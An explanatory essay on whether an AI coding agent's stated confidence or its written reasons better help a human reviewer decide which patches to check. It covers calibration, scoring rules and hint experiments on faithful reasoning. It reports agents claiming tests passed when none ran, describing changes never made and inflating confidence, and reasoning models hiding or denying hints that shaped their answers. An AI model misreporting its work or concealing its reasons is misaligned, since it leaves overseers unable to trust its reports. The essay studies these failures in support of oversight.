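# Stated confidence instead of reasons: can an AI system's reported uncertainty support human oversight?

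## The overseer's decision and two kinds of report

Human oversight of an AI system usually means that a person, the overseer, looks at the system's output and decides whether to use it. The overseer can accept the output, check it further or reject it, but seldom has time to redo the work. The decision therefore depends heavily on the oversight channel, which is the information the system provides to support it. At present the channel mostly carries rationales, which are reasons the system writes for an output after producing it. It could instead carry stated confidence, which is the probability, in numbers or words, that the system gives for its output being right. Would stated confidence serve overseers better?

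Researchers have tended to study uncertainty and explainability separately. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives each its own chapter. Its closing chapter discusses how the survey's topics intersect, but has no heading that pairs these two.

### Language models and agents

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and generates more, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece across a vast amount of writing, adjusting its internal connection strengths (weights) when it predicts wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls the result a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for a particular task.

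Fine-tuning trains the base model further for a particular use, for instance on a collection of radiology images. Another method, reinforcement learning, rewards some outputs and penalises others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer, making such answers more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can base the reward on that check.

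A model generates "I am 90% sure" by the same process as any other phrase. Pre-training teaches it how people write about their own certainty, and human feedback trains it towards answers that raters like. When a model is rewarded for passing tests, a correct patch earns the same reward whatever confidence the model states. In their basic form, none of these stages compares the stated confidence with the outcome, although developers can add training that does.

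An agent is a language model plus software that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results. A coding agent can read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and submit the changed code.

### A hundred patches and one reviewer

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a list of faults in a company's software and submits 100 patches, or proposed changes to the code. Developers call each submission a pull request, and they call accepting it into the product merging. One reviewer decides which patches to merge. Twenty of the patches are wrong, but nobody knows which, and the reviewer has time to read only 25.

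If the reviewer picks patches at random, and reading a wrong patch always reveals the fault, the 25 readings will find about five of the 20 wrong patches. The other 15 will go into the product unread. If the reviewer knew which patches to read, the same 25 readings would catch all 20. A report from the agent is useful for this choice to the extent that it raises the number caught from five towards 20, and a misleading report could push it below five. The reviewer can err by accepting wrong patches, which is overreliance, or by rejecting right ones, which is underreliance.

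The shortage of reading time in the example is realistic. At Meta, lines of code per change landed by a person rose 105.9% within a year, and changes per developer rose 51% (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell over the same period. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so the figure deserves some caution.

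Reviewers also seem to be reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI projects and found that by June 2026, human reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines on patches with traceable AI use as they had on patches in early 2024. On patches without such traces, the figure was 46%. This is a weak measure of attention, because cleaner code would also draw fewer comments, but it points in the same direction as the other evidence.

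### A paragraph or a number

The agent in the example could attach to each patch either a paragraph explaining why the patch is right or a probability that it is right.

A real experiment comes close to this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 software repairs, most spread over several files. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each patch, without being able to run the code, and returned a probability of success with a short reason. One patch was supposed to make the book catalogue Open Library return an additional identifier in its search results. The inspecting agent gave it an 85% chance of success because the new line followed the pattern of the catalogue's other identifiers and should expose the new one. Both statements sound sensible, but the patch failed because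 a different function assembled the output and left the new field out.

Neither report helped with that patch, but they would have required different work from the reviewer. The reviewer has to read a paragraph of reasons, understand it and check it against the code, and can't easily sort a hundred such paragraphs by risk. The reviewer can quickly sort a hundred confidence figures and start with the lowest. But a figure doesn't show where in the patch the fault lies, and a single case can't refute it, because 15 in every 100 patches marked 85% will fail even if the agent's figures are good. The reviewer needs a track record to know whether to believe the figures.

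Kaddour and colleagues describe the obvious use of such numbers, sending patches with low estimates to human reviewers and accepting the rest automatically. They warn that this becomes dangerous when the estimates are poor, as they were in their study. GPT-5.2-Codex, one of the three models, gave patches an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% of the patches worked.

The experiment also provides some support for rationales. Another agent, which the researchers told to look for bugs, put its confidence in the Open Library patch at 25% and named the function that dropped the field. A reviewer who read that explanation could have confirmed the fault in a minute.

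Many agents already express confidence crudely when they announce that the job is done. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent working on business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was the best available, mediocre or wrong. Reports that are nearly the same for good and bad patches cannot help anyone choose 25 patches out of 100.

How reliable the number is also depends on what it refers to. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models' confidence in entire patches was unreliable because a single missed case makes a whole patch fail. Their confidence about one specific requirement that a reviewer had challenged was much more accurate. A real agent might therefore do better to attach a separate number for each requirement. The example uses one number per patch because the reviewer decides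 on whole patches.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people and programs can more easily decide whether to trust an answer, verify it or look for more information if the model puts its uncertainty into words than if they must infer it from the model's inner workings. Guo and colleagues trained models to express uncertainty in two ways: by giving a probability for the final answer, and by writing a marker partway through the reasoning when the model becomes unsure. Only the probability is stated confidence in the sense used here, while the marker signals a need for help before the answer is final.

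### Rationales, reasoning traces and evidence

People use "explanation" for several things that an overseer should keep apart.

A rationale comes after the output. In software, the most common one is the description on a pull request, and most descriptions fit the code they accompany. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and flagged 1.7% as clear mismatches. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of mismatches by hand and most often found descriptions of changes the agent had never made. The true share is probably higher, because their automatic method missed almost half of the mismatches in its validation sample, but *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found agents' descriptions generally coherent with their edits. However, a description can match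 code that is wrong, as the Open Library patch's description did well enough. A rationale can also describe the output accurately without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what led the model to produce it.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without such steps answers "a sugar cube" and then fits each line of the riddle to sugar. A reasoning model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares them, and settles on a coffee bean. The sugar-cube explanation is a rationale, because the model wrote it to fit an answer it had already given. The coffee-bean reasoning came before the answer and so could influence it, though how far it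 did so may differ from case to case. Developers train models to write such steps because they improve results, which is a different aim from informing an overseer.

Evidence is something the reviewer can check without taking the agent's word, such as a test log or a source the reviewer can open. An agent's statement that "all tests pass" is part of its rationale, not evidence. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs. Among other things, it counts runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed but had run none.

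Evidence also has limits. A test covers only what its author thought to test, and when an agent writes both the patch and the tests, both can miss the same problem. Getting the same answer when the agent is run again is also weak evidence that the answer is right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran each task five times and describes agents that returned the same confident, wrong patch every time.

Reviewers seem to want different things when starting a review than when deciding whether to approve the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Before starting on an AI-written pull request, 66.5% wanted passing tests and 56.9% wanted a clear description, and a vague description was the most common reason for putting one off. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same survey, reports what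 most often convinces reviewers that they have verified enough. For AI-written code, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases, 23.8% chose tests, and 8.8% chose an explanation. These questionnaire answers suggest that a rationale helps a reviewer get started on a patch but rarely persuades one to approve it, though reviewers may behave differently when they have a queue of pull requests.

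### The argument in six premises

The case for putting stated confidence in place of rationales needs all of the following.

1. The overseer mainly needs to know where errors are likely.
2. Models hold information about their own errors and can report it.
3. The report stays accurate on new tasks.
4. People can act on it.
5. The model will not distort the report, or someone can catch the distortion.
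6. Rationales do the same job less well.

Premise 1 is partly a judgement about what oversight is for, so evidence alone cannot settle it, but practice at Meta supports it. A risk model there scores every code change for its chance of causing trouble in production, and a change normally needs a low score to skip human review. (Meta exempts edits that follow a fixed, already approved recipe, and one part of the company in effect waives the score for changes made by bots.) To skip review, every change except the fixed-recipe edits also needs approval from a language model that reads the code, with a stated confidence of at least eight out of ten. Adams and colleagues report that engineers later reverted changes that passed this filter at a third of the rate for other changes. Because the filter selects safe-looking changes, one would hope for a lower rate, and it does not show what a human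 reviewer would have caught. Still, a large company now relies largely on scores and rules to decide where its reviewers look. However, a separate risk model does most of this sorting, and the agent that wrote the code does not grade itself. Anyone who doubts premise 2 can point to this arrangement as the alternative.

The need to maintain code is also a reason to doubt premise 1. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 41.8% of practitioners wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code before they would begin a review. Someone has to understand a patch well enough to repair it next year, and an AI's stated probability doesn't help them understand it.

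The other five premises are empirical, and the following sections test each one. Premise 2 covers two separate abilities. Calibration means that about 80% of the patches marked 80% turn out right, and discrimination means that wrong patches get lower numbers than right ones. Premise 3 concerns distribution shift, the difference between the tasks developers trained or tested a model on and the tasks it now faces. An agent with a good record on small bug fixes may have no such record on a security overhaul.

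There is already some reason to worry about premise 4. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also asked its respondents about a change that was probably not wrong but that they could not fully verify in time. If an AI had written it, 43.9% would block it until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% if a person had. A sound patch might be held up if the agent honestly reported 85% confidence but get through if it claimed 99%. Developers would then have a reason to prefer the higher number, and any training process that rewards merged patches would reinforce it. Premise 5 fails outright for a strategic model, one that chooses its reports for their effect on the overseer's decision.

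Premise 6 is needed to justify replacing the agent's reasons with a confidence number. The first five premises alone would justify only adding the number to the agent's paragraph of reasons. The reviewer of the hundred patches could then sort them by confidence and read the reasons for the 25 with the lowest.

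## Measuring what a report is worth

An agent's reports can discriminate well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse, so researchers measure the two separately. The difference matters most when the reviewer must decide both which patches to read and how many.

### Three sets of reports on the same patches

A new batch has 100 patches, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. This time the reviewer can check any number of them. Each check takes 1 unit of effort and always finds the fault if there is one, while each missed fault causes a loss equivalent to 5 units. If a patch has probability p of being right, accepting it unchecked causes an average loss of 5 × (1 − p), which is more than the 1 unit needed for a check whenever p is below 80%. A reviewer who believes the agent's figures should therefore check every patch marked below 80% and accept the rest.

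Suppose the agent gives flat reports, marking every patch 70%. The figure is accurate, since 70 of the 100 patches are right, but because it is below 80%, the reviewer checks every patch, at a total cost of 100.

Now suppose the agent marks 60 patches 95%, of which 57 are right, and the other 40 patches 32.5%, of which 13 are right. These sorted reports are accurate too. The reviewer checks the 40, finds 27 faults, and misses the three faults among the 60. The cost is 40 for the checks plus 15 for the missed faults, or 55 in total.

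Finally, suppose the agent divides the patches into the same two groups but reports 99% confidence in the better group and 85% in the worse one. Both figures are above 80%, so the reviewer checks nothing and misses all 30 faults, at a cost of 150. These inflated reports are worse than none, because a reviewer who knew only that 70% of the agent's patches are right would have checked them all, at a cost of 100.

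The inflated reports are easy to repair if someone has kept a record of past patches. In that record, patches marked 85% work about a third of the time and patches marked 99% work 95% of the time. Replacing the reported figures with the observed ones, which is called recalibration, restores the sorted reports and brings the cost back to 55. Recalibration can't repair the flat reports, because any rule that replaces "70%" with another number gives all 100 patches that same number.

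If the reviewer reads a fixed 25 patches, as in the earlier example, the inflated reports would be as useful as the sorted ones, even uncorrected. Either way, the reviewer would take 25 patches from the lower group and find about 17 faults, compared with seven or eight from a random choice. Accurate figures become important when the reviewer has to decide how much checking is enough.

### Calibration and discrimination

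As a formula, perfect calibration means that for every confidence level q that the agent uses,

share of right outputs among those given confidence q = q

The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) treats stated probabilities as describing an imagined world in which chance decides each outcome at the stated odds. Measures of calibration error express how easily various tests can distinguish that world from the real one.

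The most common such measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, sort a model's answers into ten equal bands of confidence, with an extra band for answers marked exactly 100%. They then compute

ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

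ECE is 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0.325 − 0.85| = 0.234 for the inflated reports, and zero for the flat and the sorted reports. Because ECE ignores the direction of the error, Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Across the 11 models they tested, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, so overconfidence was 9 points.

An average over all tasks can hide large errors on some of them. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one multilingual model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 across its Portuguese answers but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Part of that gap arises because ECE tends to be overestimated in small groups, but the overall figure would still have greatly understated the error for a user who asked only about dates.

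Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC. Pick one right output and one wrong output at random. Then

AUROC = chance that the right one has higher confidence + ½ × chance that the two are tied

The batch contains 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. With the sorted reports, the right patch has the higher figure in 1,539 pairs, the two tie in 522, and the wrong patch has the higher figure in 39. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,539 + 261) / 2,100, or about 0.86. The inflated reports have the same AUROC, because inflation didn't change the order. The flat reports score 0.5, the same as guessing.

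Good figures on both measures still don't show that an agent's confidence is based on the answer it gave. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and a confidence estimator that used each question's difficulty but not the answer. The estimator had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. The paper calls such an estimator uninformative in practice, which seems too harsh for the reviewer's case. A reviewer with 100 different repairs could reasonably use their difficulty to decide which ones to read, though it wouldn't help in choosing between two attempts at the same repair.

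### The Brier score

A single number that covers both properties comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would play the scoring system and predict something other than what they believed. The score that now carries Brier's name is the average squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong:

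Brier score = average of (q − y)²

Lower is better. (Brier's original version added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large.)

To see why playing the system fails, consider a single patch. The agent believes it is right with probability p and reports q. The penalty will be (1 − q)² if the patch is right and q² if it is wrong, so the agent should expect a penalty of

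p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent's report does not affect the term p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent minimises its expected penalty only by reporting what it believes. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule. An agent whose belief is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70% and about 0.29 if it reports 99%.

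Many sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between report and outcome, the same agent's expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so an agent that was 70% sure would do best by reporting 100%. Another simple score counts a report as correct if it falls on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) classes this score as proper but not strictly proper, because no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but reports of 51% and 99% get the same score. ECE has a related weakness. An agent that could tell the good patches from the bad ones would still get a perfect ECE by marking them all 70%.

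Developers can use a strictly proper score as a training reward, but it guarantees that honest reporting is the agent's best strategy only if the agent has no other stake in what the overseer does with the report.

| Reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Patches checked | Faults missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 70% for all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Sorted: 95% for 60, 32.5% for 40 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.116 | 40 | 3 | 55 |
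| Inflated: 99% for 60, 85% for 40 | 0.234 | 0.86 | 0.227 | 0 | 30 | 150 |

Here the Brier score puts the three sets in the same order as the costs do, while ECE and AUROC each fail to separate two of them. It can do this because it contains both kinds of error. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out the split, in which f is the share of outputs that turn out right among those given the same confidence q:

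Brier score = average of (q − f)² + average of f(1 − f)

The average of (q − f)² measures miscalibration. The average of f(1 − f), known as refinement, shrinks as the groups become more uniformly right or wrong. The inflated reports have a miscalibration of 0.111 and a refinement of 0.116. Recalibration removes the miscalibration and leaves 0.116, which is the whole score of the sorted reports. The flat reports have no miscalibration, so their score of 0.21 is all refinement. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every strictly proper score splits in a similar way, so the distinction doesn't depend on squaring the errors.

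A Brier score is hard to interpret without the success rate of the tasks. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes, a forecaster who always states the overall success rate r scores r(1 − r). With 70% of patches right, this is 0.21, the flat reports' score. With 95% right, it would be 0.0475, which looks far better than the sorted reports' 0.116 even though the forecaster gives no information about any particular patch. A fairer comparison measures how much the reports improve on r(1 − r), which for the sorted reports is 0.094, or 45% of the possible improvement. Forecasters call a ratio of this kind a skill score and the improvement itself resolution. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is, so they are safer for comparing agents than for rewarding them.

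### Flat and miscalibrated reports from real models

Both failures occur in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested small language models on factual questions and mathematics. It compared their stated confidence with the agreement among ten answers that the model gave to the same question. On the 842 questions with both signals, stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, but agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the average success rate of 28%, much as the flat reports do. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, it never rose above 50% after calibration, so a reviewer with the 80% rule would have checked every answer in those nine. The largest model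 had 7 billion parameters, so the result illustrates how ECE can mislead but may not hold for current systems.

Newer and much larger models gave reports closer to the inflated ones, though with errors in the opposite direction. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line, along with results from related experiments, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 that anyone could get by always answering 50%, mainly because the models were underconfident. Underconfident reports would lead a reviewer to make unnecessary checks, rather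 than to miss faults as inflated reports would.

Igoe and colleagues also tried recalibrating the probabilities with a simple curve. This brought calibration close to that of a model they had trained specially for the task, but it left the ranking unchanged, as such a curve always does. Fitting the curve also required hypotheses already known to be true or false. A team that reviews patches collects similar data as it works, provided it also finds out what happened to the patches it accepted.

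### How much a calibration error costs

The damage from a calibration error depends on the decision. Suppose a missed fault costs 10 units instead of 5. The reviewer should now check everything marked below 90%, which includes the inflated group marked 85%. The inflated and the sorted reports then lead to the same 40 checks and the same three missed faults, so the total cost is 70 units with either report. An ECE of 0.234 added 95 units when a missed fault cost 5, but it adds nothing here because the errors no longer change which patches the reviewer checks.

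Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that ECE sets a loose upper limit on what a reader can lose by trusting miscalibrated figures. A low ECE therefore suggests that taking the figures at face value will do little harm, but a high ECE does not necessarily mean the harm will be large.

A miscalibrated forecast can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 100% on 99 of every 100 rainy days and 0% on 99 of every 100 dry ones. On the remaining days it gives 49% or 51%, which is slightly miscalibrated. People who act on the second forecaster's reports do at least as well as they would with the constant 50%,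 whatever they are deciding. Informative forecasts don't always have this advantage, and the inflated reports lose to a constant forecast, 150 to 100. Feng and colleagues propose comparing any two forecasters by the largest advantage one could give over the other in any decision, after putting all decisions on a common scale. This measure suits a developer who doesn't know what each customer will use the figures for. A reviewer who knows the costs can calculate the totals directly.

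### The value of information

The measures so far apply only to probabilities, and a paragraph of reasons has no Brier score. Comparing the two kinds of report requires a measure that works for any signal. Decision theory has one, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply to explanations. Imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each possible signal goes with each possible state of the world, and who always takes the action with the best expected payoff. Then

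value of information = expected payoff of the ideal decision-maker with the signal − expected payoff of the same decision-maker without it

In the patch example, the best policy without reports is to check everything, at a cost of 100. A signal that identified every fault would reduce the cost to 30, because only 30 checks would be needed, so perfect information is worth 70. The flat reports are worth nothing, while the sorted reports are worth 45, nearly two thirds of the maximum.

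The inflated reports are also worth 45, even though the reviewer who believed them did 50 units worse than with no reports. The ideal decision-maker knows that this agent's "85%" means 32.5% and acts on that. So the value of information measures what a signal contains, and calibration matters when the reader takes the figures literally. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same distinction between a signal's value when used optimally and the value people get from it, since they may misread it or weight it wrongly. It adds that a signal's value to someone who already has other information depends on how the two combine. For example, a report that flags only the faults a reviewer would have noticed anyway is worth little to that reviewer.

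### Explanations and an ideal reader

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use this framework to analyze an AI system that receives an input, makes a prediction, and produces an explanation by applying a fixed procedure to the input and the prediction. They prove in Proposition 1 that the explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction.

The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce signal B from signal A without knowing anything more about the state of the world, then B can't be worth more than A in any decision. Economists call B a garbling of A. The explanation is a garbling of the input and the prediction, because a reader who has both could apply the fixed procedure and write out the explanation unaided. Receiving it doesn't change the reader's probabilities, so the best action and its expected payoff stay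 the same.

For patches, the input would be the task and the company's existing code, and the prediction would be the patch. An ideal reader who had all three and knew everything about how features of code correlate with faults would learn nothing from the agent's description of its work.

Stated confidence also adds nothing for this reader if the agent derives it from the task, the code and the patch. The figure is then one more garbling of what the reader already has, so the same proof applies. Randomness in how the model generates the figure makes no difference, because noise unrelated to the faults carries no information about them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman show, as a corollary, that even the prediction itself adds nothing for an ideal reader who has all the model's inputs. Hullman and colleagues make the equivalent point about prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built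 to include the right one with a chosen frequency. The proposition therefore counts as much against probabilities as against explanations, so it does not support replacing reasons with confidence.

The result no longer applies once the agent has seen something the reader has not. A coding agent may have run tests, queried a database or abandoned two earlier attempts. If the reader has no record of this, both a confidence figure and a paragraph of reasons could give the reader new information.

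Here the probability does have a special position. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that someone who wants the best average outcome needs only the probability of each state given everything observed, and can discard the observations themselves. The reviewer compares the probability with 80%, and a reason could alter the decision only by altering the probability. (Someone who wants to guarantee a minimum outcome with high probability, Simeone shows, can work from a well-chosen prediction set instead.)

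This is the strongest theoretical argument for stated confidence, but it applies only to a probability that uses all of the agent's information. Calibration is a much weaker condition. Simeone gives the example of a forecast that ignores the observations and always reports the overall rate, which is calibrated but uninformative, like the flat reports. An agent could pass every calibration test and still leave out most of what it knows, and its reasons might contain some of what the number omits. An ideal reader can ignore anything useless, so in theory receiving the number alone is never better than receiving both, and any case for leaving out the reasons has to rest on the limits of real readers.

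### Readers without the inputs or the time

Real reviewers usually have access to the code, but they lack the time to study it and the ideal reader's knowledge of what every feature of it implies. Guo, Ustun and Hullman write that offering people an explanation "assumes irrationality", meaning that people fail to extract everything their information contains. They describe several ways this can happen, and the kind of report that would help depends on which one occurs.

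Some readers take in the input only imprecisely, as when a reviewer skims a long patch. An explanation can help them by pointing to the parts that matter, if following it is easier than studying the code. Others have the right beliefs but choose badly under pressure. An explanation may let them judge whether a particular prediction is right, for instance by showing that the agent relied on code they know is out of date. A third group knows nothing about how the inputs, the predictions and the truth are related, so they have no basis for assessing an explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that an explanation for these readers would have to state something about the truth directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Stated confidence is therefore most valuable to the overseers who know least. Because they are also least able to notice that the figures are inflated,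 someone else has to check the calibration.

A calibrated figure can also mislead an overseer who knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the sorted reports mark 60 patches 95%, and ten of these, including all three faulty ones, touch a payments system with rules the agent never saw. The 95% figure is calibrated for the 60 patches together, but only 70% of those ten are right. A reviewer who knows about the payments rules should check the ten, which lowers the total cost from 55 to 50, but will skip them if they defer to the figure. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that a probability calibrated on the model's information can lead to worse decisions when the reader has additional information and trusts the number over it. The number also doesn't show which facts the agent took into account. The reviewer would know exactly where their own knowledge was needed if the agent included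 a sentence such as "I assumed all payments are in euros."

Reasons can also make checking easier, which the comparison of probabilities leaves out. If the agent's reasons helped the reviewer find the right part of the code and halved the effort of each check, checking all 100 patches would give a total loss of 50, compared with 55 for the sorted reports without reasons. With both reasons and sorted reports, the reviewer would make 40 checks at half the effort and miss three faults, for a total loss of 35.

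The time spent reading the paragraphs counts against them. If reading a paragraph takes a quarter as long as a full check, reading 100 takes as long as 25 checks. Even if reading them revealed every fault, adding the 30 full checks would bring the total to 55, the same as for the sorted reports, which require almost no reading. If a paragraph makes a wrong patch look right, the missed fault also counts against it.

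People can capture much less of a signal's value than it contains. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) examined a task in which a flickering face was one of the useful clues. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value. People's decisions contained about 15% when they worked unaided and only about 30% after they saw the AI's predictions.

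*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates losses from following the AI too often or too seldom overall from losses from following it about the right amount but on the wrong cases. A reviewer who checks 40 of the patches, the right number under the sorted reports, but picks them at random will miss 18 faults on average. The total loss is then 130 instead of 55, and the whole difference comes from choosing the wrong patches. A reviewer who starts with the lowest-marked patches but stops after ten will have a total loss of about 126, with the excess due to accepting too many patches unchecked. More accurate figures could persuade the second reviewer to continue, but the first already has accurate figures and isn't using them.

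## What reasons given after the fact can and cannot show

Reasons can save a reviewer time only if they are true. An agent that writes "I changed the search function because that is where the field gets lost" claims both that the field gets lost there and that this is why it wrote the patch. Either claim could be false. The reviewer can check the first by reading the function, but the second is much harder to check.

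### Plausible and faithful reasons

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to comment on a model's decisions. Its explanations can be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful, because it learns to produce what a person might have said, regardless of what the model did.

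*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu under which an argument for an answer can be correct regardless of how the model arrived at that answer. Suppose a colleague's comment in a bug report guesses at the fix, and the agent adopts the guess but writes that it traced the fault through the code. If the colleague was right, the agent's argument for the patch may be convincing and sound, but its account of how it found the fix is false. By contrast, the agent that inspected the Open Library patch could well have based its 85% on the pattern of the other identifiers, as it wrote, but the patch still failed.

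There are general reasons to doubt that language models explain themselves faithfully. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it produced that answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the decision the model is supposed to explain.

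### The hint experiment

Researchers cannot look up a model's true reasons for an answer, so they supply one themselves and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 498 multiple-choice questions.

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say C. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C.
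3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as having influenced the model. Set all other cases aside.
4. Read the reasoning trace from the second run and note whether the model acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The inference depends on the hint being the only change between the two runs. It can still be wrong, because with four options, a model that switched its answer at random would land on the hinted one a third of the time. Young reduced this problem by setting the models to answer with as little randomness as possible.

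*CRoS* (2026) proposes a training method to make reasoning more faithful and gives an example involving a number sequence. Seven versions of a model all correctly answered 1 but switched to 0 when a hint suggested it. Most then justified 0 without mentioning the hint. Two versions acknowledged it, including the one trained with the new method, so training may reduce this failure.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in 2023. As Young recounts, they added biases to prompts for hard reasoning tasks, for instance by arranging the answers to the worked examples in a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations never mentioned it.

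Those models wrote out steps because the prompt asked them to. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason before answering. According to Young's account, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from earlier work in which a model denied seeing any hint while using it.

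All these rates are for reasoning traces, but overseers often see only the final answer. Young compared the two with a simple keyword search and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only about 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The instructions asked the models only to choose one option, so a brief reply had little room to mention the hint. Still, someone who read only the final answers would usually not have learned about the hint.

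### Measurements on newer models

Young tested 12 publicly downloadable models, which acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of influenced answers. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

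The definition of acknowledgement matters a great deal. Young judged the same answers with two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether each trace depended on the hint. In the other, a trace counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained certain keywords, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
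|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the second row, models nearly always used words such as "the professor believes", but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of the traces as presenting the professor's view as a basis for the answer. An overseer needs that explicit link, because a passing mention doesn't show that the opinion determined the answer.

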